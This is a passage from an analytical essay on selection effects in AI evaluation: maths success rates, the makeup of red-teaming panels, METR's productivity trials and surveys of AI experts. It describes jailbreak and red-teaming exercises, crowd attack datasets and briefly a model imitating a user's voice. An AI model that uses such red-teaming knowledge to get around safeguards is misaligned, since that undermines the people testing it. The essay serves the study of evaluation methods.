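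A reader who sees only the list of successes could conclude that the model can solve hard problems in many fields. Knowing how many problems were attempted, the reader can also estimate that a similar problem, tried in the same way, has about a 6% chance of a full solution. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI made nearly 11 attempts per result, so if failed attempts cost the same, the total cost per result was about $1,100 to $11,000. This estimate excludes at least one expensive exception, the result on the Riemann zeta function, which OpenAI produced outside the standard procedure.

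Not everyone saw the denominator. The day after the release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that "We know nothing about the failure rate". The figure of 4,000 was already in OpenAI's repository, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported it in a subheading the same day. Marcus's other complaints, about the missing description of the model and its training, do not depend on his claim about the failure rate.

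Besides the total, readers need to know how the problems were chosen. A week before the release, AGMAI, an advisory group of mathematicians, recommended in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) that a company releasing many results at once should explain how many problems of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve and how it chose the problems. With 4,000 attempts, the random error in the 9.3% is only about one percentage point either way, but the same model would have scored higher on a list with more easy problems and lower on one with more famous ones.

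This makes Leech and colleagues' comparison hard to interpret. They observe that 372 out of 4,000 (9.3%) is well below the 45% success rate OpenAI had announced earlier. Both figures could be accurate, without the model having got worse, if the earlier one came from a shorter list of more promising problems.

### Lists that somebody else chose

A developer has less room to choose when outsiders set the problems. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemini on 700 questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. They report progress on 13. The model found apparently new solutions to five of these, or 0.7% of the 700, and already published solutions to the other eight. The rate is for a model from early 2026 and isn't a fair comparison with OpenAI's later one. Without the full account, an announcement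 of "13 open Erdős problems" would have concealed the 687 others and the fact that eight of the 13 were open only in the database.

First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, had far fewer problems. Eleven mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems. OpenAI states in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it ran an internal model on all ten, and it shared the attempts. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026), OpenAI believed that at least five of its proofs were right. When the organisers ran their own test, AI systems produced proofs for all ten problems, and two were correct. Nobody could have improved these scores by leaving out failures. But ten problems are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Even if the ten were a random sample of such problems, five successes would be compatible with a long-run rate anywhere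 from about 19% to 81%.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved problems, graded by significance with the help of an editorial board of mathematicians. The institute argues that the best AI results are impressive but that it is hard to tell how common they are among problems that matter, so it offers the collection as "something of a 'denominator'". The collection's purpose and selection criteria are stated, but a developer can still try it many times and announce only the best run, so the number of attempts must be reported with the score. Because the editors chose problems they considered significant, a success rate on the collection estimates success on problems of that kind, not on everything mathematicians work on.

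## Who sits on red-teaming panels, and what does that change?

Red-teamers mostly invent their own tests and often judge the answers too, so a company that chooses a panel also chooses much of how its model is tested. By contrast, Epoch AI's editors fix the list of problems in its collection, whoever attempts them. A narrow panel can find real flaws, but if it finds none, that is only weak evidence that the model would withstand attacks its members would never have thought of. Published accounts often leave out who the members were.

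### How companies fill a panel

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six exercises that they found through public reports and news stories. Some teams were hand-picked specialists, some were crowds from an online platform or live event, and some were language models that attacked other models. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, add academic groups, specialist firms and public competitions with prizes. They note that a developer's own staff generally make the first decisions about which risks to test, because they already know the model.

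For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 red-teaming practitioners in China. Five were in-house red-teamers, three were engineers who did red-teaming alongside their main job, and two worked for outside contractors. The others were five university researchers, a product manager and an external expert. More than half had less than a year's experience. One contractor's firm recruits aggressive users, whom it calls "high-quality users", and places them among the professionals. Ren and colleagues found their interviewees through social networks and referrals, so the proportions don't describe the industry.

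The type of panel also affects how long people search. In the six exercises from 2024, crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the other exercises ran for six or seven months before the model's release. Feffer and colleagues report that the crowds concentrated on harms that were quick to produce and may have left harder ones untested.

Who employs the red-teamers also matters. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because it has a conflict of interest, while outsiders who might recommend it have no power to enforce it. All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Another contractor told Ren and colleagues that leadership had ordered a halt to the attacks, and added, "They want the blue team [the defenders] to win."

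### What OpenAI discloses about its testers

Ahmad and colleagues list what a developer might disclose about a red-teaming exercise: which versions of the model people tested and when, the categories of risk, the testers' backgrounds and areas of focus, and examples that influenced decisions. The list doesn't include the number of testers, how the developer chose them, their pay or their confidentiality terms. Elsewhere in the paper, they recommend fair compensation and strict control of sensitive findings, but they give no rates or contract terms.

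OpenAI's 2024 report on GPT-4o listed red-teamers' fields, including chemistry, political science and psychology, and added that the testers had reported these themselves. The last detail is useful because declared expertise in English did not predict better performance among the crowdworkers tested on pronouns.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a safety overview that cites "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing", meaning attempts to get around the model's refusals. The overview also reports that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers. It doesn't give the number of testers or their fields, countries, pay or confidentiality terms.

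The card's section on robustness reports results on 1,810 attacks from arenas run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack. It describes the attacks as "curated" and dates them to the first two quarters of 2026, but doesn't state how the curators chose them or how many people wrote them.

Companies have tended to disclose more about crowd testers than about experts. In the six exercises, Feffer and colleagues usually found some cost information, such as hourly pay, when the testers came from a crowd, but none when they were experts. No company gave the full cost of an exercise.

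### Anthropic's crowd of 324

The best-documented crowd of red-teamers comes from an early study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The AI company Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 17 through Upwork. Anthropic published their 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to respond harmfully. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, and Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. The work cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attempt.

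About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attempts, averaging over 600 each, compared with about 28 for everyone else. Because Mechanical Turk workers earned more by finishing more tasks, some reused a template with small changes, so the number of attempts overstates their variety.

Only 115 of the 324 red-teamers completed a survey about their backgrounds. Almost two-thirds of the respondents had a college degree, about twice the national share that the paper cites. One described themselves as Hispanic, and none was under 25. The researchers collected the data anonymously, so they could not link anyone's background to the attacks that person tried or to how well those attacks worked.

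The survey respondents may therefore have produced very little of the dataset. Assuming that respondents outside the 50 prolific workers made an average number of attempts for that group, the 115 would account for about 8% of the attacks if none of the 50 answered the survey, and about 85% if all of them did.

### Did the prolific workers drive the main finding?

Ganguli and colleagues compared four types of chatbot at three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Only the type trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became harder to attack as size increased. RLHF here meant training the chatbot to score highly with a program that rates how harmless and helpful an answer is.

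A few prolific or unusually skilled workers could have produced this pattern by chance if they had attacked some models more than others. The researchers assigned models to workers at random, and they also checked for the problem with a statistical model that amounts to

y = μ + uᵢ + m + b₁x + b₂z + ε

Here y is how well an attack worked, μ is the overall average, and uᵢ is a personal adjustment for worker i. m is the effect of the chatbot's type and size, x is a score for how harmless the worker's stated plan was, z marks which platform the worker came from, and ε is random error. A worker who does well against every chatbot gets a large uᵢ, so their skill no longer counts against the chatbots they attacked. The main finding still held with these adjustments.

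The check gives each worker one adjustment for all the chatbots, so it would not detect a prolific worker whose favourite approach failed only against large RLHF models. It also can't correct for judgments that most of the crowd shared. The trend with model size appears in the automated harmlessness scores but not in the workers' own ratings of their success. The scoring program was trained on the crowd's choices of the more harmful of two answers, and the RLHF chatbots were trained to score well on it, so a different crowd might have produced a different scorer and different chatbots.

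### What the crowd did not try

When Anthropic's staff attacked the models informally, they found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowdworkers' data. The crowdworkers had also never asked for harmful computer code, although the models had trained partly on Python code. Ganguli and colleagues had kept the instructions open to encourage creativity, but they suggest that the instructions could have mentioned code, or that more specialists might have thought of it.

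Even when workers asked about a dangerous subject, the researchers could not tell whether the workers could judge the answer. Someone who knows no chemistry may count a confident but useless recipe as a success. Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to grow as models become more capable, because testers will need more knowledge to assess the risk of the models' output.

Ganguli and colleagues also had three reviewers judge samples of the attacks. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on a scale that corrects for chance, and rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to success or failure. A success rate from this exercise therefore depends on who judged the attacks as well as who made them.

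### When testers belong to the group under attack

For *STAR* (2024), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google recruited 313 people in the United States, seeking an even spread of gender and ethnicity. Of these, 225 attacked a chatbot and 286 judged conversations, with many doing both. When an attack was meant to produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, members of that group made half of the attempts and other people made the rest.

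| | Members of the targeted group | Other people | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers: attempts that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | No |
| Attackers: attempts that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | No |
| Raters: hate-speech rule judged broken | 50% | about 41% | Yes |
| Raters: stereotype rule judged broken | 44% | 41% | No |

Group membership did not clearly affect how often attacks succeeded, but it did affect judgments about hate speech. At the observed rates, a developer that used only outside raters would record about 90 fewer hate-speech failures per 1,000 conversations. Members were more likely to object when the chatbot referred to their group indirectly or repeated a flattering stereotype. Outsiders seemed more willing to excuse an answer with a disclaimer.

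Only 17% of the conversations had raters from both groups, so some of the gap may come from differences between the conversations. The paper also reports the combined figure for the two rules inconsistently. Its text gives 45% for members and 30% for outsiders, but its tables give 38% or 39% for outsiders, which fits the separate results much better.

Weidinger and colleagues also grouped conversations by topic, drawing on their own red-teaming exercise, Anthropic's, a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, and conversations that ordinary users had flagged as bad. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30% of the user-flagged conversations but no more than 1.3% of those in any of the three exercises, partly because users complain about ordinary mistakes while red-teamers look for serious harm. The gap still means that nobody could use these exercises to estimate how often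 a chatbot goes wrong in everyday use.

### Instructions also shape the result

A panel's members work within limits that others set. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 works on red-teaming, 38 with human attackers and 190 with automated ones. Some stated no requirement for participants' expertise, while others used licensed professionals. Participants had between 30 minutes and two weeks, and some instructions never defined a harmful answer.

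The researchers then tested the effect of the instructions experimentally. They rewrote the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and gave each to the same AI attacker, which generated 22,500 attacks on five models. Changing the type of harm in the instructions typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (about 1.31). Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions contained examples (21.7% versus 14.4%), but that comparison is weaker because the examples came with particular original instructions that also differed in other ways.

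The experiment shows that the design of an exercise can substantially change its result. It can't show how a panel of chemists would get different results from a panel of students, because it involved no human participants and did not vary the attackers' expertise.

### How much reassurance a clean result gives

Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw that a fraction p of suitable testers would find in the time allowed. If n such testers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

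P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of suitable testers would find the flaw, a panel of 50 misses it with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

| Suitable testers on the panel | 2% would find the flaw | 0.2% would find it | Nobody in the pool could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% missed | 98% missed | 100% missed |
| 50 | 36% | 90% | 100% |
| 150 | 5% | 74% | 100% |
| 500 | under 0.1% | 37% | 100% |

Enlarging the panel works well in the first case, slowly in the second, and not at all in the third, such as when the flaw appears only in a language that nobody in the pool speaks.

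The number of suitable testers can be much smaller than the reported panel size. If finding the flaw takes a virologist and the panel of 50 includes ten, the first row applies, and the chance of missing the flaw is 82%. Testers with the same training may also try the same ideas. If all 50 thought exactly alike, the panel would be no better than one tester and would miss the flaw 98% of the time.

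The same arithmetic shows how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a safety officer thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the flaw. If 50 suitable, independent testers find nothing, that chance should fall to about 27%, which is 0.36 divided by 1.36. If nobody on the panel could have found the flaw, it should stay at 50%. An announcement that "50 outside experts found no serious problems" fits either case, and readers need to know who the experts were to tell which one applies.

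### Is red-teaming a search or a survey?

A defender of red-teaming could object that this criticism treats a search for flaws as if it were a survey. A flaw that a panel finds is real even if the panel doesn't represent the people likely to exploit it. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier security work by Wood and Duggan, who argued that red-teaming "is not an audit" and that treating it as one could lead people to share less about weaknesses.

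A flaw that red-teamers find is real no matter who sits on the panel. Ahmad and colleagues report that red-teamers found GPT-4o unintentionally imitating a user's voice, which led OpenAI to develop new safeguards and tests. A team searching for flaws should often be unrepresentative, since a few people with rare skills may find more than hundreds of typical users. A critic who disputes a finding has to show that the output was harmless or that the tester misjudged it.

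A company that cites the absence of findings as evidence of safety is making a claim about all the places the panel might have looked. Feffer and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". OpenAI similarly warns that observing no failures in its automated alignment tests does not establish that Astra would respect every restriction in other settings.

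Comparisons between models also need a defensible sample of testers, because the mix can decide which model looks safer. Suppose 30% of chemists' attacks and 10% of linguists' attacks succeed against model A, and the rates are reversed for model B. If chemists make 80% of the attempts, A fails 26% of the time and B 14%. If linguists make 80%, the figures swap and A looks safer, even though every failure in both exercises is real.

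For its 2024 report on o1, OpenAI asked members of its Red Teaming Network, a group of outside testers, to talk to o1 and GPT-4o side by side without knowing which was which, and to rate the conversations. Hiding the names prevents bias towards the newer model, and running the conversations in parallel ensures that the same people test both models. Neither step makes the topics the testers choose representative of the risks that matter.

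A set of attacks can also favour the newer model because of when the attacks were written. In one of Astra's automated tests, attacker programs wrote prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that two earlier models were therefore expected to score lower. Half the prompts came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training. This addresses the concern that Astra had practised against the same attacker, but it does not address the older models' disadvantage.

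The Gray Swan comparison may have the same problem. The estimated chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra with safeguards and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the curators chose attacks because those attacks had worked on earlier models, some of that difference comes from selection, but if they used other criteria, more of it reflects Astra's defences. A sentence explaining how they chose the attacks would show which is the case.

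A panel's choices can also affect later tests. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like the ones red-teamers had written for the image generator DALL-E 3, then turned the results into automated tests. This makes good use of expensive human work, but subjects the original panel never raised may be missing from the much larger test, whose size makes the gap harder to notice.

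### Withholding names without withholding criteria

Companies have good reasons to protect red-teamers' identities. The work involves writing prompts that would look terrible out of context, and Weidinger and colleagues promised their testers that nobody would attribute the prompts to them. A specialist known to have tested a model's knowledge of weapons might attract people who want that knowledge. Ahmad and colleagues also warn that red-teaming can cause psychological harm, especially to members of marginalised groups. Recruiting raters from groups targeted by hate speech may improve the judgments but also place more of this burden on those people.

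These reasons rarely apply to selection criteria. A developer could report, without identifying anyone, that it invited 60 microbiologists with doctorates, that 40 from nine countries accepted, what it paid them, and how long they must keep their findings confidential. For a very small specialty whose members all know each other, the developer could name a broader category, such as "life sciences". Feffer and colleagues include such details in their questions for anyone planning an exercise, which cover the criteria for including and excluding members, the reasons for those criteria, and the blind spots the team may have.

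They also recommend that developers name significant risks they knowingly left untested. A precise list of untested weaknesses could guide an attacker, but a developer can usually avoid this problem by describing the gap broadly, for example by stating that all the testers worked in English.

Researchers can compare groups of testers while keeping individuals anonymous. Anthropic could have used random codes instead of names to link each worker's survey answers to their attacks. Weidinger and colleagues published success rates by group membership without identifying any testers.

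Red-teaming reports should disclose any confidentiality terms. If testers have agreed not to discuss an exercise, outsiders can't treat their silence as a sign that they found it thorough.

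## What happens when participants choose whether to take part?

A company can publish its rules for choosing people and still end up with an unusual group, because the people it invites choose whether and how to take part. METR had this problem when it tested whether AI speeds up programming. In its first trial, in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. In the second, which began that August, some programmers refused to work without AI, and others left out the tasks they most wanted to use it for. METR published the second trial's results with a warning that they were unreliable.

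### The first trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers through METR's professional networks and by contacting active contributors to popular open-source projects. The programmers had worked on their own projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it.

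The researchers estimated the effect of AI with the equation

log T = α + βA + δ log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the forecast of the time without AI, and ε is random error. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, which came to 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The researchers included F because the forecasts predicted task times well, which makes the estimate more precise. The tasks with AI had an average forecast of 116 minutes, against 106 for the others, and including F also corrects for this chance difference. Comparing average times without this adjustment gives a slowdown of 34%.

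The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reproduced the 19% slowdown from METR's public data. That figure is the effect on a typical task, and Lijo estimates that total hours rose by 24%. With a method suited to small groups, the interval around the 19% runs from just below zero to 42%, so the evidence for a slowdown is weaker than it appears from METR's own interval.

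Participants had some choice even in this trial. They picked the tasks, and the researchers asked them to split any that would take more than two hours. One participant said, "It was the same set of tasks, but sampled from the small end." But participants had to commit to finishing every task, whether or not they were randomly assigned to use AI on it, and they left only seven tasks unfinished without AI and six with it. Programmers who finished everything were still 21% slower with AI. Participants deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because the tasks proved too hard, and the researchers found no sign that the ban on AI was the reason.

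### The second trial

METR kept the coin toss for the second trial but cut the pay to $50 an hour. METR (2026) reports data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, ten of whom had been in the first trial.

| Group | Time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
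| Second trial, 47 new programmers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero. The people, tasks, tools and pay had all changed, so the change from 19% more time to 18% less doesn't cleanly measure how much AI improved. METR thinks AI was probably saving programmers more time by early 2026, but it bases this largely on conversations with participants.

In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say they distrust the results mainly because more programmers were declining to take part, as they did not want to work without AI. Those who did take part had also become choosier about their tasks. In METR's survey, 30% to 50% of them said they had withheld some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

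Some participants were also less likely to finish a task if the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

### Why random assignment did not help

Randomly assigning tasks makes the ones done with AI similar, on average, to the ones done without it, but it can't make either group similar to the tasks that nobody submitted.

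Suppose, hypothetically, that programmers have 300 tasks and submit 200. The trial correctly finds that AI saves 4% of the time on those 200. If AI would have saved 50% on the other 100, the true average is

(2/3 × 4%) + (1/3 × 50%) ≈ 19%

This calculation assumes that every task would take equally long without AI. If the withheld tasks would take twice as long as the others, AI would save 27% of the total hours.

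As with the Facebook vaccine survey, collecting more data in the same way would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure, here 4%. The interval for new programmers is 24 points wide in METR's second trial and 37 in the first, so the newer figure looks more precise, although METR trusts it less.

Unfinished tasks cause a different problem. People abandon them after the coin toss, so the tasks finished with AI can differ from those finished without it. Suppose AI has no effect on how long tasks take, half of the tasks take one hour, and half take three. Programmers finish everything when they can use AI, so their average is two hours. Without AI, they give up on half of the three-hour tasks, and their average for the rest is one hour and 40 minutes. AI then appears to make people 20% slower. METR's adjustment for forecast time would remove this error if the forecasts were perfect,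 but not if people abandon the tasks that turn out harder than they expected.

### How large could the bias be?

METR regards its estimates as a likely lower bound on how much time AI saves. That is right only if programmers can tell which tasks AI will speed up most. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that they can, since its participants were wrong about whether AI was helping them. But people can misjudge the average and still be right that AI helps more with one task than another.

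*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (TFD, 2026), estimates that AI reduced the time tasks took by 6% across the whole second trial. The reduction was 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Programmers therefore seem to have predicted, to some extent, where AI would help more, which is some evidence for METR's view.

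The support is weak, however. TFD gives no margins of error and uses the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger gap. The threshold also favours long tasks, since nobody can expect to save an hour on a 40-minute task. The gap may therefore partly reflect task length.

The size of the bias depends on how many tasks are missing and how much time AI would have saved on them. The table below extends the hypothetical example, still assuming that AI saves 4% of the time on the submitted tasks and that all tasks are the same length. The 12% column uses TFD's estimate for the more promising submitted tasks, and the 90% column matches the participant's example of two hours instead of 20.

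| Share of all tasks withheld | True saving if AI saves 12% on them | If it saves 50% | If it saves 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 5% | 9% | 13% |
| One third | 7% | 19% | 33% |
| One half | 8% | 27% | 47% |

METR's survey result of 30% to 50% can't be used to choose a row, because it is the share of programmers who withheld at least one task. A programmer who withheld one task out of 50 counts the same as one who withheld 40. METR's impression is that selection affected a minority of tasks, which would make the bottom row too pessimistic about the trial. The table also leaves out the people who refused to take part.

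TFD tries to allow for both kinds of gap by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the programmers are missing, and that they resemble the ones AI helped most in the existing data. For the missing programmers, it uses the largest saving estimated for any individual, 25%. This gives an overall saving of about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large saving, and cautions that no such calculation can correct for selection without data on what is missing. The 20% figure could still be too low if many of the withheld tasks were like the 20-hour one.

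### How pay can change which tasks people submit

Lower pay can discourage people from joining a trial and affect which tasks they submit. A programmer who values an hour of their time at $100 might have a task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. If the coin toss rules out AI, the task takes 18 extra hours. The programmer gains $900 on those hours if the trial pays $150 an hour but loses $900 if it pays $50, so the lower rate gives them a reason to withhold the task. The loss is greatest for tasks on which AI saves the most hours, which are the most important ones for the trial to include.

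METR thinks the lower pay rate contributed to the problem, but that higher expectations of AI were the main cause. It based this view on interviews and surveys. The trial can't separate the two causes, because the pay fell while the tools were improving. METR could separate them by randomly offering some programmers $50 and others $150, then comparing how many join and what they submit.

### METR found the gap by asking

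A dataset doesn't show that participants withheld tasks. Someone who had only the records of the 800 tasks would see a larger trial than the first, with more varied projects and the same random assignment. METR learned about the missing tasks by asking participants what they had left out, and it published their answers alongside its estimates.

The researchers could have learned more by asking each programmer to log every task they withheld, with the same two forecasts they gave for submitted tasks. The log would have shown how many tasks were missing and how much time the programmers expected AI to save on them. These forecasts might be wrong, but the researchers could check how accurate the same programmers' forecasts were for submitted tasks.

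### What METR has tried since

In February 2026 METR listed several possible replacements for the trial. One is to assign each person to use AI for all of their tasks or none. That would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join if they risked losing AI for the whole study. Another is to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

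In spring 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI helped them, but only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. METR notes that trials may become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

The list of studies on METR's *Notes* page, which runs to mid-November 2026, includes no new trial comparing programmers with and without AI. On 30 November, METR published a pilot study with a different design, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR gave each participant eight hours to make the same program run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast.

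Participants in this pilot didn't have to give up AI and couldn't choose an easier task, so the pilot avoids two of the main problems with the second trial. But it measures the gain from one model to another on a single task, not how much faster people are with AI than without it. Volunteers also still decide whether to join.

### How other people repeated the results

In a table, the 2025 paper lists conclusions that its evidence does not support, the first being that AI fails to speed up many or most programmers. Becker and colleagues also found signs that the slowdown was larger on tasks the programmers knew well. The one participant with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor, the AI code editor that most of them used, was faster with AI. These comparisons involve too few people to be conclusive, but they are reasons not to assume that other programmers would get the same result.

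People left out much of this when they repeated the finding. Rogelberg (2026), in the Fortune article *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*, warns that the sample was small and specialised, but gives the participants' average experience as five years. That was their average time on one project, and most had been programming for over a decade. Rogelberg also describes the AI tools as brand new to them, although 93% had used tools like ChatGPT before and 44% had used Cursor.

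In July 2026, five months after METR's update, the Chinese news site Sina published *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), which means "Writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%". The headline refers to developers in general, although the summary below it specifies experienced open-source programmers. The headline's figure is also wrong, because taking 19% longer to do the same work lowers output per hour by 16%.

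The correction spread more slowly than the original result. Birchtree's blog post *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) recalls that the first study was "all over the place", but the blogger came across the February update only months later.

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, responds to posts claiming that METR's second trial had now found an 18% productivity boost. That figure covers only the ten returning programmers. The posts leave out the 4% figure for the 47 new ones and METR's warning about both figures.

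## How far do surveys of AI experts depend on who is asked?

People who receive a survey decide whether to answer it, just as METR's programmers decided whether to join its trial. Survey organisers also have to decide who counts as an expert on AI, since no exam or licence settles that. They have relied on conference papers, membership of a society, citation counts, invitations and employment at an AI company. The resulting groups give nearly the same answer to some questions and very different answers to others, and a small change in wording can move the result even further.

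### Five definitions of an expert

The research group AI Impacts defines the experts for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI by where they have published. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, explains that in 2023 the organisers wrote to around 20,000 researchers, who were all the authors from five leading AI conferences and one journal whose contact details they could find. Pew Research Center surveyed people in the United States who had written or presented work at AI conferences. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its own community for a 2025 report on the future of the field.

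The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a standing group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Anthropic surveyed its own employees in August 2026.

| Survey | Who counted as an expert | Experts who answered | One result |
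|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six leading venues | 2,778 | Even odds by 2047 that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people |
| AAAI, 2025 | The society's community | 475 | 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce human-level general AI |
| Pew, 2024 | US-based conference authors and speakers | 1,013 | 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years |
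| LEAP, 2026 | A panel from four fields | 277 in the 2025 wave above | 57.5% expected a positive effect on the US over 20 years |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Employees | 1,334 | 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 |

Only Pew and LEAP asked about the same thing. Their experts gave almost the same answer, but their samples of the public differed. Pew found that 17% of American adults expected a positive effect, while LEAP's figure for the public was 42%. The gap between experts and the public was therefore 39 percentage points in Pew's survey and about 15 in LEAP's. The choice of public sample can matter as much as the choice of experts. Some of the difference may come from the roughly 20 months between the surveys, or from differences in recruitment or answer options.

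Response rates are also hard to compare. About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 responded. Pew's survey of the public had a response rate of 91% (5,410 of 5,961 people), but everyone it asked already belonged to a panel. The rate falls to 3% when Pew also counts people who had declined to join the panel or had since left it. An expert panel could similarly get replies from nearly all its members each month even if most of the experts it first approached had declined to join.

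### One questionnaire, four groups

Measuring how much the choice of experts matters requires putting the same question to different groups, as Müller and Bostrom (2016) did in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and how likely such AI was to turn out well or badly for humanity.

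| Group | Invited | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 2048 | 35% |
| Attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 111 | 65% | 2040 | 36% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | about 250 | 10% | 2050 | 19% |
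| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 100 | 29% | 2050 | 21% |
| All | 549 | 31% | 2040 | 31% |

People at the AGI conferences, who wanted the field to pursue general intelligence again, expected it to arrive ten years earlier than the most cited authors did. They gave a 90% chance that AI far beyond human ability would follow within 30 years, while the most cited authors gave it 50%.

Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended, so people in those groups knew who was asking. The two groups made up 36% of the people invited but gave 68% of the responses. The AGI attendees alone gave 42%, which helps explain why the overall median is 2040 even though the other three groups all had medians of 2048 or later.

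The paper's abstract reports a chance of "about one in three" that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would lower the average from 31% to 25%, or one in four. This assumes that the people who did not reply would have answered like those in their group who did, which is a big assumption for the Greek association, where nine in ten did not reply. The 25% figure is not the "right" answer either, since it gives 46% of the weight to Greek researchers simply because the association had a long mailing list.

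These forecasts are more than a decade old and useful mainly as history. The comparison still shows that a pooled figure can depend on how many people from each group replied, so it helps that Müller and Bostrom published each group's results.

### Were worried researchers likelier to answer?

The best-known result of the AI Impacts survey is that the median respondent in 2023 put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. For one version of the question, the median was 10%. Critics argue that the many AI researchers who are not worried about such risks had less reason to open the survey and would have given lower answers. They say nobody can rule this out when the response rate was 15%.

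The possible size of the error is easy to calculate. Roughly 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If researchers with that view were k times as likely to answer as everyone else, their true share of the population would be

true share = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6k)

| How likely worried researchers were to answer, compared with others | True share who put the risk at 10% or more |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 40% |
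| 1.5 times as likely | 31% |
| Twice as likely | 25% |
| Three times as likely | 18% |

Non-response could well have inflated the share of researchers who reported being worried. But the true share would be as low as 5% only if worried researchers were almost 13 times as likely to answer as other researchers, which would be an extreme difference.

The 5% median is more sensitive to who responded. Grace reports that on one set of questions the respondent at the 45th percentile also answered 5%, so at least 55% of respondents gave 5% or more. If people with such answers were up to 1.2 times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true median would still be at least 5%. If the difference in response rates was larger, the true median could be lower, depending on how many people answered well above 5%.

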